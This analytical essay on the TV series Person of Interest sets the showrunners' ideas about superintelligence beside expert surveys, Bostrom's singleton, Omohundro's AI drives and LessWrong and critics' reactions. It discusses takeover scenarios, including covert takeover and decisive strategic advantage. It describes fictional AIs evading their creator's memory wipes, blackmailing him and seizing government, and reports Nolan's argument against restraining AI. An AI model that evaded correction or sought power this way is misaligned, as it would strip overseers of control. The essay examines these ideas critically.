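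Nolan's forecast differs from the experts' partly because he used a looser definition. A machine could have "roughly human-like" intelligence and still be unable to do most people's jobs, so his target might be reached years earlier. But it would be hard to explain the whole gap of 16 to 26 years that way.

The survey has weaknesses of its own. More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended the conferences, and Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host those. People who thought the whole idea confused may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to settle the matter. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that has reviewed such surveys, considers the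 group of highly cited authors the only sample without the usual problems of selection. It contained just 29 people. (Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later surveyed 2,778 researchers.)

Müller and Bostrom also warned that they were measuring opinion, not making well-founded predictions. They noted that people tend to predict AI is about 25 years away, no matter when they make the prediction. So the survey can't show that Nolan's forecast was unreasonable, but it does show that he wasn't repeating what most experts believed. He had either better information than they did or more confidence in his friends.

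Plageman's talk of existential risk was closer to expert opinion. Assuming that someone built such a machine, even the highly cited authors, who were much less worried than the AGI researchers, gave an average 8% chance to the worst outcome and another 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance.

The experts were more doubtful about a sudden leap to superintelligence of the kind Nolan had described in 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty years. The highly cited authors gave only 50% for the thirty-year period.

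### How well the bomb comparison works

Nolan and Plageman used the Manhattan Project to make different points. In the BuzzFeed interview, Nolan said that the present era's Manhattan Project was the effort to prevent nuclear terrorism, which people had been working on quietly for ten years. In that version, the Machine resembles the bomb because a government built it in secret to deal with an enemy. In January 2014 he had used the comparison for private companies that hold enormous amounts of data. He had immediately added that only states had ever used nuclear weapons and the power had stayed with them, while data gave the same sort of power to anyone who could collect it. Plageman's version came last and was about a race and a danger to all of humanity.

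The comparison with the atomic bomb works best for the corporate race. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb did so because they feared Germany would build one first. After the war, it turned out that the German programme had never come close. People can therefore take part in a dangerous race even when their rival is barely competing, as long as they believe the race is real. If Page and Zuckerberg each thought the other was about to build AGI, they might have taken risks that neither would have taken alone, even if both were wrong.

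The comparison with the atomic bomb also applies to what happens after somebody wins the race. Nolan told io9 in January 2014 that Samaritan owed a good deal to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer discovers that the Soviet Union has one too. He said that America hadn't remained the only country with the bomb and that Cold War spying had helped the others, so the writers "couldn't resist the possibility of a second Machine". Software spreads even more easily, because a country that steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium and large factories to produce it, while Greer needs only a copy of Samaritan and the government's surveillance feeds.

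The corporate race to build AGI differs from the atomic bomb project in its commercial incentives. The bomb had one buyer and one purpose, while the corporations Nolan described wanted an intelligence they could industrialise, and they could earn money from weaker versions long before they reached AGI. A government that wanted to slow them down would have to restrain a profitable industry rather than control a weapon it owns.

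The builders of the bomb also knew what they were trying to make. Physicists had understood by 1939 that splitting uranium atoms releases energy, and the first test, in July 1945, was an unmistakable success. There is no comparable test for AGI. Müller and Bostrom had to invent a term before they could ask experts about it, and one expert still objected that he couldn't say what a "typical human" was. It is hard to say which company is ahead when the companies don't agree on what would count as AGI.

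The comparison is least useful for the danger that worried Plageman most. People decide whether to drop an atomic bomb, but he was asking about a machine that makes such decisions itself and doesn't care what happens to people.

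## 2014 to 2016: how the showrunners thought a superintelligence would behave

Nolan and Plageman needed comparisons other than the Manhattan Project to imagine what a superintelligence would do by itself. Nolan talked about the CIA, the early history of life and people's belief in gods. Plageman talked mostly about Finch, who has made something cleverer than himself and isn't sure he can control it.

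The showrunners' ideas also had to work as drama. A war between two AIs provides more plot for a series than one AI ruling unopposed. AIs that work in secret let the story stay in present-day New York, which Nolan considered one of the show's strengths. The ideas may still be true, but their success on screen isn't evidence that they are.

### A machine with many minds

In January 2014 Nolan told Gizmodo that he liked stories that "de-anthropomorphize the machine", meaning they don't treat an AI as a person in a box. He said most science fiction gives an AI a single voice and a single plan, but he thought of the Machine as more like the CIA, or any other large and complicated organisation. In 1959 one group within the CIA was working towards killing Fidel Castro while another down the hallway was courting his friendship, in case he became an ally.

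Nolan had the history roughly right. A CIA officer met Castro during his visit to the United States in April 1959, and in December a senior colleague proposed Castro's "elimination". The murder plots that a Senate committee uncovered in 1975 began in 1960.

Nolan said that having many minds lets the Machine keep a different relationship with each person and be sincere in all of them. It honours the terms Finch wanted and behaves quite differently with Root. Nolan compared this with *Her* (2013), Spike Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with an AI and learns that it is also talking to thousands of other people and loves hundreds of them. He expected people to find such relationships "alienating and difficult". In that week's episode, Root had spoken for the Machine to Control, a senior intelligence official. Nolan said this was Root's version of the Machine, but that other versions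 didn't invalidate what she said.

His two examples show different things. The AI in *Her* has many conversations at once, as today's chatbots do, but it could have the same goals in all of them, whereas the CIA's two groups had opposite goals for Castro. Departments work against each other partly because people keep secrets, communicate slowly and compete for money, and the parts of a single AI might have none of those problems. Even the Castro example is consistent with one careful planner who prepares for both outcomes and chooses later.

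If Nolan was right, though, an AI would be much harder to trust. A frank conversation with one part of it would reveal little about the others, and Finch couldn't infer from his years with the Machine what it was planning with Root.

The series moved away from this idea as viewers grew fond of the Machine. As late as January 2015, Nolan told Gizmodo that the show's AI was "not really anthropomorphized at all". In the fifth season, Root dies and the Machine takes her voice. Plageman said in TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses on Finch's New Mindset* that the showrunners had never given the Machine a voice before, and that if it chose anyone's, it would be Root's. Root was also the one who called the Machine "she". Nolan said in The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook* that Root believed in the Machine as a being, while Finch always called it "it". He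 thought it sad that people in the West have to give a thing a gender to personify it.

Nolan said in TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* (2016) that if the arc of the series belongs to anyone, it belongs to the Machine, which learns to use its powers "gracefully". This is a story about one mind growing up, which would be hard to tell about an organisation like the CIA.

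In the later episodes, memory keeps the Machine one mind. At the end of the fourth season, the team saves only a fragment of it, which Root compares to a strand of DNA. Nolan asked in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections*, "Will it be the same Machine when you turn it back on?" A year later, he described the copy that survives the finale as an amnesiac who wakes up and finds notes explaining who it was.

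### What the series took from Colossus

By then, Nolan had acknowledged that the second AI owed a lot to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Readers of io9 had spotted the influence, and he was so pleased that he pointed out another borrowing to Gizmodo, the voice of Colossus in an elevator scene in the second episode of the third season.

In the film, the scientist Charles Forbin seals Colossus, the American defence computer, inside a mountain so that nobody, including him, can tamper with it or switch it off. Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two computers soon develop a language their makers can't follow. When the governments cut the link, the computers launch nuclear missiles until the governments restore it. The computers then merge, and Colossus announces to the world that it is now in charge and will abolish war.

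*Person of Interest* kept the film's second machine, its arms race and the inventor who has locked himself out of his own creation. But the show's two AIs never merge, and Samaritan never tells the public that it has taken over. Nolan later gave reasons for both changes, although he didn't present them as a reply to the film.

### Many AIs or one

In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show* (May 2014), Nolan objected to what he called "convergence", the idea that machine intelligences and uploaded human minds would eventually join in one great consciousness. He associated this idea with Kurzweil. He admitted that his credentials were "very dubious", but he thought convergence didn't fit how life had developed, because new forms of life multiply and compete, and seldom converge.

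His example was an "explosion of multiform life" in the Cretaceous period. He probably meant the Cambrian, when most of the major animal groups appeared, more than 500 million years ago. Nolan thought something similar was beginning online, where computer viruses and worms were like single-celled organisms. They would eventually cohere, by design or by accident, into something that people recognised as AI. A period of competition would follow, either short or very long, in which a "pantheon" of intelligences used humans against one another.

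Nolan came back to the subject several times. In January 2015 he complained that people took the singularity to mean "a single Singularity", and in April he called the idea "oversimplified" in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4 Finale* (2015). Plageman used a political comparison in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014). He described a Cold War in which each AI has operatives around the world, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but Samaritan is dominant and the Machine has gone underground.

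The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which the usual rules break down. It does not imply that there would be only one AI. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Nolan's argument is a fair reply to that idea, but the separate idea that one machine would defeat all the others is harder to answer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the second idea a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. This could happen if a breakthrough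 in AI gave somebody a decisive lead, which they could use to stop everyone else from catching up, and good enough surveillance might make their position permanent.

Bostrom allowed that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, so a machine with many departments could still rule alone. Nolan's CIA comparison and his pantheon are therefore separate ideas.

The history of life supports Nolan's view less than he thought. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor and use nearly the same genetic code. If life did begin as several different things, as he told Gizmodo, only one of them has left any known descendants. The great burst of animal forms happened about three billion years after life began.

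Life stayed diverse after that partly because no organism is best everywhere. A shark's advantages are useless on land, and sharks can't foresee which other species will evolve and stop them. The analogy fails where Bostrom's argument begins, because a superintelligence might have neither limitation. It could run on any suitable computer, and it could recognise that someone was building a rival and sabotage the work.

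AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a great power thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough. No country got thirty years ahead, because rivals copied the leader's machines and hired its engineers. But if rivals still needed six months to copy a breakthrough in AI, that ordinary delay could be decisive.

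Nolan has been right about the beginning, since several companies have built AIs of similar ability. But they trained these systems deliberately, and computer worms played no part. The present competition also doesn't show what would happen if one system got far ahead of the rest.

He said in January 2015 that Samaritan might be very interested in "strangling its rivals in the cradle", or in cultivating them. In the story, Samaritan first tries to build a rapport with the Machine, then decides to destroy it. By the end of the fourth season, Samaritan has driven the Machine out of its hiding place in the national electrical grid and into a briefcase.

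The fifth season also casts doubt on a lasting balance between AIs, since the weaker one needs human help to survive. Fowler and Goldman reminded the showrunners that the Machine loses to Samaritan trillions of times in simulated battles before it wins the real one. Nolan partly credited that training for the win. He compared the last fight to a contest between two champions whose armies have been destroyed, with each AI reduced to its sparest form. Plageman added that Finch's virus had weakened Samaritan enough to make the two more evenly matched.

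As far as anybody knows, only one AI is left at the end of the series. Plageman said so in a Deadline interview quoted by TV Series Finale, and he thought it important that the surviving AI "considers humanity". The Machine isn't a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since it doesn't govern anyone. But it has no rival to oppose it, so people are relying on its restraint.

A world of competing AIs wouldn't necessarily be safer for people. The AIs in Nolan's pantheon fight their battles through people, and Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton was that it could end dangerous arms races. His main argument against a singleton was that everything would depend on it. When a country goes bad, its people can flee and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, but a singleton would have no neighbours and leave people nowhere to flee.

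### A takeover nobody notices

Nolan had a serious argument behind his game of asking "What if it already happened?" He told Gizmodo that people attributed natural events to gods for thousands of years, and now understand that weather is only weather. So if an AI subtly manipulated markets, politics and people's lives, they probably wouldn't suspect that anyone was behind it. They would see chaos while "a dark structure" took shape. He added that people had heard so much about conspiracies that they might refuse to believe in a real one of this size.

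The first half of this argument is weak, because billions of people still believe in gods, and many who don't are quick to see a plot behind an election or a market crash. The second half is better, because if thousands of people already blame hidden forces for everything, someone who has found a real one will sound like the others.

The "correction" in the fourth-season finale shows what Nolan meant. Samaritan kills people it regards as disruptive or disloyal, in scattered incidents across the city, while Control, misled by the clues, believes it is about to bomb the Supreme Court. Nolan told TVLine that since Snowden, people had resigned themselves to someone digging around in their lives, but they wouldn't know when somebody had used the information "to subtly reorder things" around them. He said the most terrifying dystopia is one you can't see, because you think things look great.

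In a small real example, Facebook researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week in January 2012 to see whether it would change their mood. Most people learned of the experiment in 2014, after the researchers had published their results. A company can evidently influence people on a large scale without their noticing, but the effect in this case was tiny and a long way from control of a country.

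Bostrom had also written that a superintelligent singleton might make its presence "virtually undetectable" in daily life and act only as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions. But he was describing an AI that already rules. An AI that was still gaining power would be much harder to hide, because somebody would have to supply its computers, electricity and data.

Plageman said in *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem* (Roffman, 2014), when discussing how the human characters hide, that Osama bin Laden's compound had aroused suspicion because no telephone or internet signals came out of it. Finch's team avoids that mistake by taking ordinary jobs under false names. An AI in hiding would also have to look ordinary, but Samaritan often doesn't. It stops crime in New York for a day and crashes the stock market, partly, as Nolan explained, to send a message to powerful people.

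Even in the series, the takeover is secret only from the general public. Officials supply Samaritan with data, and Control's agents act on the information it gives them. The Snowden leaks had shown how much damage one insider can do to a secret programme, so Nolan's scenario is plausible only if the people who know about the AI are willing to protect it.

### Why people work for Samaritan

Nolan thought many people would protect a superintelligence because they believed in it. In May 2014 he had warned that the conflict would be "a lot more complicated" than an evil AI against a good one, and he objected when io9 called the character Greer a fascist. He said Greer grew up in England during the Blitz, joined MI6 and spent his life fighting fascism, and concluded from this that "humans make terrible rulers".

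Nolan liked to write villains this way. He told The A.V. Club that the Joker was in some respects one of the most ethical people in *The Dark Knight*, because he was the only one who hadn't broken his own rules. Samaritan's employees are sincere too, as Nolan implied in his joke about Facebook. Plageman recalled a scene in which Greer tells Root that they are not so different. He said both were preaching loyalty to a greater god, but each served a different machine.

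Nolan told Gizmodo Australia that Samaritan was organised much like Finch's team, with an AI in charge and recruits whom it knows "better than anyone else does". Both sides are sincere, so viewers can't judge which is right by sincerity.

How each AI treats people who refuse it is a better test. Late in the third season, the Machine gives the team the number of a congressman who is about to help Samaritan get the government's surveillance feeds, and they realise that it wants him dead. Finch refuses and walks away, and the Machine doesn't punish him, whereas Samaritan kills people who are disloyal to it. Some of the people who serve Samaritan are surely afraid, so belief only partly explains why they serve it.

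### Finch's limits and what they cost

Finch's refusal also had a bad result, since the congressman lived and Samaritan got its feeds. But to prevent that, Finch would have had to kill a man on the recommendation of a machine whose reasoning he couldn't check. In September 2014 Plageman compared Finch with J. Robert Oppenheimer, because both men were troubled by what they had made.

Two years later, Plageman told The A.V. Club that Finch had never been comfortable with the idea of "building something that's more intelligent than us" and still expecting to control it, so he put a limiter on the Machine. Root has always begged him to remove it, because they are losing to "a much more diabolical creation". When discussing the team's need to rebuild the Machine in the fifth season, Plageman raised her question again, asking what the point was if Finch was going to limit it again.

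Nolan was also impressed by how quickly machines were overtaking people. In June 2016 he told Fowler and Goldman that "we're out of intellectual challenges that we're superior at", because, he said, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten a grandmaster at chess. AlphaGo had actually won at Go, and a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. People were still better than machines at most intellectual work in 2016. Finch's worry applies to a machine that is generally more capable than people, which AlphaGo was not.

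Root's position is strongest if defeat is otherwise certain. *'Person of Interest's Amy Acker on Root's New Beginning*, a TV Insider interview with the actor who plays her, quotes her last appeal to Finch in its introduction: "we're not going to win this way". If Samaritan will rule permanently unless somebody stops it, a risky ally may be better than a safe one that loses. But the same reasoning would persuade both sides in any race to drop their precautions, and it assumes that the Machine will remain friendly with no limits on it. Finch can't test that in advance, and viewers can be fairly confident of it only because Plageman and Nolan decided to write one AI with morals and one that might have none.

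The limits also may not have worked. Finch made the Machine delete its memories every midnight, but well before Samaritan existed, the Machine was getting around this by having them printed out and paying office workers to type them back in each day. That supports both Finch's fear that people can't control something smarter than themselves and Root's view that there was little point in trying.

Nolan also had a moral objection to the limits. As early as 2013, in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, he said that Finch had made a life and then "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing". In 2016 he told Gizmodo Australia that he found it strange that every conversation about AI began with putting chains on it. He argued that the West had been establishing since the Declaration of Independence that all intelligent beings have rights,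 and had lately become more considerate towards animals.

He blamed some of this on Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm a human, the second makes it obey orders, and the third lets it protect itself only when that doesn't conflict with the other two. Nolan said that Asimov meant the laws as a starting point for drama and that the robot stories are about how they fail. But people still treated them as a model, even though they start from the assumption that an AI is worth less than a person. He thought Finch and Root were really arguing about self-determination.

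His history is too generous, since slavery continued in the United States for almost ninety years after the Declaration. He also combines two questions that Finch has to answer separately. The Machine might deserve freedom and still be dangerous, just as people have rights and courts sometimes lock them up. Even if it deserved no rights, removing its limits might be the only way to beat Samaritan.

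In the end Finch uses the virus. Nolan told TVLine that Finch put off this "nuclear" option for so long because of what it would do to the Machine, and that the world could recover from the economic damage. The virus is Finch's most effective means of control, but it works on both AIs equally, no matter how carefully he limited one of them.

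## How rationalists, effective altruists and AI-risk researchers received it

Finch fears that nobody can control a machine cleverer than its maker. Regulars on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, were arguing about this long before most people had heard of superintelligence. They call themselves rationalists, and many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main causes.

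Few rationalists, effective altruists or AI-risk researchers are known to have commented on Person of Interest, though it is a network drama about two superintelligences. Most of those few liked it, with reservations. The known record consists of about eight short comments on LessWrong, a blog post by one AI researcher and an entry in a list on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### LessWrong in May 2014

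In May 2014, a LessWrong reader copied part of Nolan's BuzzFeed interview into the forum's open thread, which is for remarks too short for their own post. The reader wrote that the series was "apparently getting pretty explicit about real-world AGI concerns". The word "apparently" suggests that the reader was reacting to the interview more than to the episodes.

The reader understood the showrunners to believe that AGI was possible very soon and would probably be "inimical to humans by default". In the quoted passage, Nolan discusses the corporate race and his ten-year forecast but makes no such claim. Many people on LessWrong did believe it. They thought an AI would end up harming people unless its designers managed to make it care about them, because very few of its possible goals leave room for human welfare. Nolan was more hopeful, and he came to dislike the assumption that every AI must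 be restrained.

The same reader complained that the series was still about privacy and data mining, and did not explore what might happen "if you could cut humans off the general research and industry loop". An AI that can do research can help design a better AI, which can then design an even better one. If machines also run the factories and power stations, they no longer need people for anything. This was one of the main reasons people on LessWrong expected AI to become dangerous quickly, but it played little part in the series. Samaritan depends on human agents to the end, partly because a television drama needs roles for actors.

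Somebody else replied that the series did show something they had seen "very rarely" outside LessWrong, an AI "taking over a person". They probably meant Root, who by the third season was acting on instructions that the Machine spoke into her ear. "Taking over" is too strong, since Root volunteers, but she illustrates how an AI without a body could still be dangerous by finding someone to act for it. Yudkowsky had tested a similar idea in 2002. He played an AI locked in a computer, talked by text to two people who were sure they would never let it out, and persuaded both to release it.

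A third person had watched only the first episode and asked why a machine that can foresee a murder can't tell the killer from the victim. Another user replied in a simple letter-substitution cipher, which people on the forum use to hide spoilers. This user explained that the Machine can tell, but Finch no longer controls it and has left himself only a tiny back door, and thought there must be "someone really competent behind the show" because the writers had foreseen the objection.

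In another LessWrong thread from about the same time, for film and television recommendations, someone called Person of Interest "a pretty good show", praised its acting and look, and said that the second and third seasons dealt with AIs that influence and control humans to achieve their programmed objectives. Another viewer replied that they had given up halfway through the first season because it was ignoring privacy and the balance of power. A different LessWrong reader had the opposite complaint, that the series was stuck on privacy.

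### Omohundro and the drives of an AI

Steve Omohundro had thought about dangerous AI for longer than most of the commenters. On October 5, 2014, two weeks into the fourth season, he announced a conversation he had recorded with the showrunners for the third season's DVD and said he was "thrilled" to have taken part. He called the series excellent and wrote that it "beautifully explores a number of important ethical issues regarding privacy, security, and AI". He said the third and fourth seasons were about what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict with one another.

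This is sincere praise from an expert, but he was also announcing a DVD he appears on. He didn't compare the series with any other drama about AI or say that its AIs behave as real ones would.

In his best-known work, the 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody programmed it to do either.

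Suppose a computer's only goal is to win games of chess, and it chooses its actions by how many wins it expects from each. If somebody switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if it came to prefer draughts.

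The computer could win more often with faster processors. Processors cost money and use electricity, so it has a reason to get both. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure a disease or find terrorists, because a system that is switched off can't do those things either, and more computing power would help with both. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless the designers deliberately counteracted them.

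A few months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, because most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". It wouldn't have to hate anyone, he wrote, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill.

Omohundro's argument shows only that a system would have a reason to do these things, not that it would do them. A computer that has to win a single game in the next hour gains almost nothing by taking over a power station. One whose goal is to do whatever its operators want might let them switch it off. The argument also assumes that the system plans ahead and judges its actions by how well they serve a fairly stable goal, and an AI that had only learned a collection of habits might not behave like that. Still, a designer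 who ignores the argument is relying on luck to avoid this behavior.

The Machine behaves much as Omohundro predicted when it evades Finch's nightly deletion of its memories. According to Person of Interest Wiki, office workers retype the memories for a company whose chief executive, Ernest Thornhill, is a human identity that the Machine invented. Thornhill also buys payphone companies. The Machine contacts Finch through payphones, so it is acquiring resources as well as protecting itself.

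Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, We Confront the Tragedy of AI* attributes the scheme to the Machine's "strong sense of self-preservation", and Root takes a similar view when she tells Finch, "You killed it every night." Omohundro's explanation is that the Machine has to recognise plots that develop over months and can do that better if it remembers the day before, which doesn't require a sense of self.

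The Machine's drive to survive has limits, since it goes on helping Finch after he releases the virus that threatens both AIs.

Samaritan's clearest attempt to acquire resources comes in January 2015, when it begins to carry out a plan to take over the US government. Controlling the government would secure the surveillance feeds Samaritan depends on and give it power over the people best placed to shut it down. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* treated the plan as an illustration of an open letter urging caution about AI, which scientists were signing at the time.

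Samaritan, however, is a less convincing case than the Machine. Omohundro was warning about systems that seek power even though nobody wants them to. Greer, Samaritan's operator, wants it to govern humanity, so it is doing what he hoped for when it seizes power.

The Thornhill story was broadcast in the spring of 2013, before the third season began, so the writers didn't get it from the DVD conversation. They could have read Omohundro's paper by then, or worked out for themselves that a machine with a job to do would resist losing its memory every night.

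### The *Elementary* episode "Bella"

In November 2014, CBS aired "Bella", an episode about AI, in its detective series *Elementary*, which the network later kept when it dropped *Person of Interest*. That week, the LessWrong user pjeby wrote a post about the episode titled *TV's "Elementary" Tackles Friendly AI and X-Risk*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and "friendly AI" was the forum's usual name for an AI that is safe for people.

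Bella is a program that may be the first real AI. Someone steals its source code, then its creator is murdered by means of a computer, and Sherlock Holmes has to consider whether Bella killed him for refusing to connect it to the internet. One character explains that an AI trained by people pressing a reward button might decide to kill everyone and replace them with a machine that presses the button all the time. This is Omohundro's argument again, since the AI's goal is to have the button pressed and humans are an unreliable way of achieving it.

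The probable culprit is a professor who is worried about AI. He asks whether the survival of the species isn't worth compromising one's values for. One commenter thought the professor was a mixture of Yudkowsky and Stephen Hawking, and his fictional think tank a mixture of two real institutes that studied AI risk.

pjeby was most pleased that Bella hardly resembles a person. It keeps telling Holmes that it doesn't understand his questions, yet remains a plausible suspect. In the comments, pjeby added that the writers had explained the ideas better than many journalists do. Another user was less impressed and collected clichés from the script, such as a young expert's remark that intelligent machines will one day "evolve to hate us".

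Two people brought up *Person of Interest* in the comments. One recommended "Prophets", an episode from the previous month in which early versions of the Machine try to blackmail and kill Finch for constraining them. The commenter thought it was a rather good way to show ordinary viewers that an AI might attack its creator, and also approved of how the series gradually reveals how severely Finch has handicapped the Machine. But they found the heroes' strategy "absolutely ridiculous" and asked why a team of two to four people spends its days saving individuals when a hostile AI is active.

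The other had just watched the current season in one go. They were glad that the series "doesn't ridicule the idea of AI being dangerous in ways that we don't expect", but found its treatment "somewhat ham-fisted". Their example was a plot about tablets that Samaritan is going to distribute to children. One of the Machine's allies inspects the tablets' operating system for ten minutes, destroys the factory, and then feels bad because he found only one possibly suspicious line of code. A real operating system has millions of lines, which nobody could check in ten minutes.

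The complaint about strategy is fair, although the team keeps saving individuals mainly because CBS had bought a procedural. Even in the fourth season, most episodes needed a new person to rescue. *Elementary* had an easier task, since its AI had to be plausible for only one episode and the question of Bella's guilt could stay open for most of that episode.

By that time, *Person of Interest* had been telling a story about two rival AIs for months, yet here it came up only in the comments on a post about another series. Surprise probably explains some of the difference in attention. Few viewers would have expected a Sherlock Holmes series to discuss reward buttons, and "Bella" used LessWrong's own examples, including a research institute for existential threats.

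### Lists of recommended fiction

Effective altruists have recommended several other series about AI. In February 2021 Brian Tan published *A ranked list of all EA-relevant documentaries, movies, and TV series*, which covered about thirty titles he had watched since 2017, roughly in order of how useful he had found them. He put *Next* first, a ten-episode drama from 2020 about a technology company that creates a dangerous superintelligence. The show's creator, Manny Coto, had read a good deal about AI safety. Tan added that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, had liked the show too. One commenter recommended *Next* to people who wanted to understand "what the big deal is" with AI safety. Another praised the British series *Humans* for its treatment of the rights that artificial minds might have.

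Tan found most of his titles by searching Netflix for words such as "artificial intelligence", so he could easily have missed a crime show. He may never have seen *Person of Interest*, so his order isn't a verdict on it.

In 2022, an Effective Altruism Forum user wrote about another rival series in the post *AMC's animated series "Pantheon" is relevant to our interests*. In the comments that October, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that most fiction about AI relies on the same tropes, such as the evil corporation and the "plucky young friends fighting for humanity". He thought that lazy screenwriters were misleading the public about the risks. *Person of Interest* has versions of both tropes, with Decima as the sinister corporation and a small group of friends fighting for humanity.

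The EA Forum also keeps an index, *Existential risk fiction*, of posts about such stories. Its introduction, last revised in April 2022, gives three examples: *Don't Look Up*, *The Man Who Saved the World* and *Terminator*.

*Some examples of EA Themes in Fiction*, a list from about August 2023, soon after the release of *Oppenheimer*, finally included *Person of Interest*. It recommended the series alongside six other works, including *Schindler's List*, the miniseries *Chernobyl* and the video game *Outer Wilds*. The entry joked that a series about rival superintelligences gets made by not telling the network, pitching it as a "buddy-cop drama with a twist", and revealing the real plot slowly. Nolan says he told CBS about the AI from the beginning.

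The entry also called the series "a candidate for the most underrated TV show of all time". That is the highest praise known from either forum, but its author wrote the list somewhat off the top of their head and used superlatives freely, having just called *Outer Wilds* the best video game ever made. The list included no other drama about superintelligence, so it doesn't show how the author would have ranked the series against others.

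There is no good evidence that people concerned with AI risk regarded *Person of Interest* as television's most serious drama about superintelligence. Only a handful are known to have written about it, mostly under pseudonyms, and they took it seriously without ranking it above other such dramas. More may have admired it without writing about it. LessWrong was unusually quiet from about 2015 until its relaunch in 2017 and 2018, so few people were there to discuss the show's last season and a half.

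Willison (2016), a programmer, came closest to ranking the show against other fiction about AI. In *Tell me when to quit*, his advice on which television series to abandon and when, he recommended continuing with *Person of Interest*, which he considered "by far the smartest fictional depiction of artificial intelligence I've seen anywhere".

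## 2014 to 2016: what technology and science-fiction critics said it got right

Willison gave no reasons for his verdict, but science-fiction writers and critics did. One of the keenest was Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist and former marine biologist. His best-known book, *Blindsight*, is about creatures that are intelligent but not conscious. Watts at first thought *Person of Interest* was terrible and gave up on it after a month. He went back only because people he respected, some of them scientists, kept telling him it had improved. In April 2015 he wrote on his blog that it was perhaps the most "consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen.

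io9, whose old articles are now on Gizmodo, had come round two years earlier. Gizmodo's *The best hour of science fiction television I’ve watched in forever*, a review of the second-season finale from May 2013, compared the series with *Max Headroom*, a 1980s satire about an AI television presenter. By April 2014, in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Is Making Political Science Fiction Relevant Again*, the site was calling it the best science fiction on any network. Annalee Newitz, who had founded io9, wrote a farewell to the series for Ars Technica in June 2016. That October the critic Abigail Nussbaum published a long essay, PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* (2016), which ranked it among the most thought-provoking series on television.

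These critics were mostly comparing *Person of Interest* with other television shows, which they had a low opinion of. Watts thought that only *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, a short-lived *Terminator* spin-off, had come close, and that *Battlestar Galactica* was really about politics and religion. A series could be better than those and still be wrong about AI, but the critics also named particular things they admired, which can be compared with the episodes.

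### The Machine's voice

Watts had dreaded hearing the Machine speak, because science fiction had overused the computer voice. A scene at the start of the second season won him over. After Root kidnaps Finch, Reese stares into a street camera and demands help. A payphone rings, and he hears unconnected words, including "uncertainty", "romeo" and "zulu", each cut from a recording of a different person. Watts compared the message to an old-fashioned ransom note. He concluded that the Machine might be awake but was "not remotely like us".

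The scene is very good, but it reveals less about the Machine's mind than Watts thought, because the odd words are a code that Finch designed. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, they stand for the titles and authors' initials of library books. Each book has a Dewey Decimal number, and these numbers make up a social security number. The Machine could evidently use plain English too, since in a flashback to 2003 in the same episode, it texts Finch the word "Stay" several times to keep him from walking in front of a car.

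Watts considered human-sounding computers a lazy convention. The chatbots that appeared after the series ended do sound human, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. But he was still right that intelligence needn't resemble ours, and a chatbot's fluency is poor evidence that its intelligence does.

### Only a number

At first Watts also found the social security numbers "kinda wonky", since the Machine knows much more than it tells. He changed his mind when he learned that withholding information was a safeguard against everyone who might use the system, including Finch.

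io9 came to admire this more once there was a rival to compare it with. In May 2014, Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* described how Samaritan, on its first day, labels people "deviant" for watching pornography, criticising the government or downloading pirated films. The Machine sees all this too and keeps it to itself. io9 called Samaritan a "privacy-eradicating AI".

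Giving people only the information they need is a sound principle, and careful organisations follow it when they limit employees' access to records. It protects the millions of people whose numbers never come up much more than it protects those whose numbers do. In "Relevance", a second-season episode that Nussbaum cites, Shaw's partner starts to ask who supplies the names of the people he and Shaw execute, and their employers try to kill them both.

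A number without an explanation is also easy to misread. In the third-season episode "4C", officials receive Owen Matthews's number and assume the threat is that he might give embarrassing testimony. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine was warning them about a plan to crash the plane he was on.

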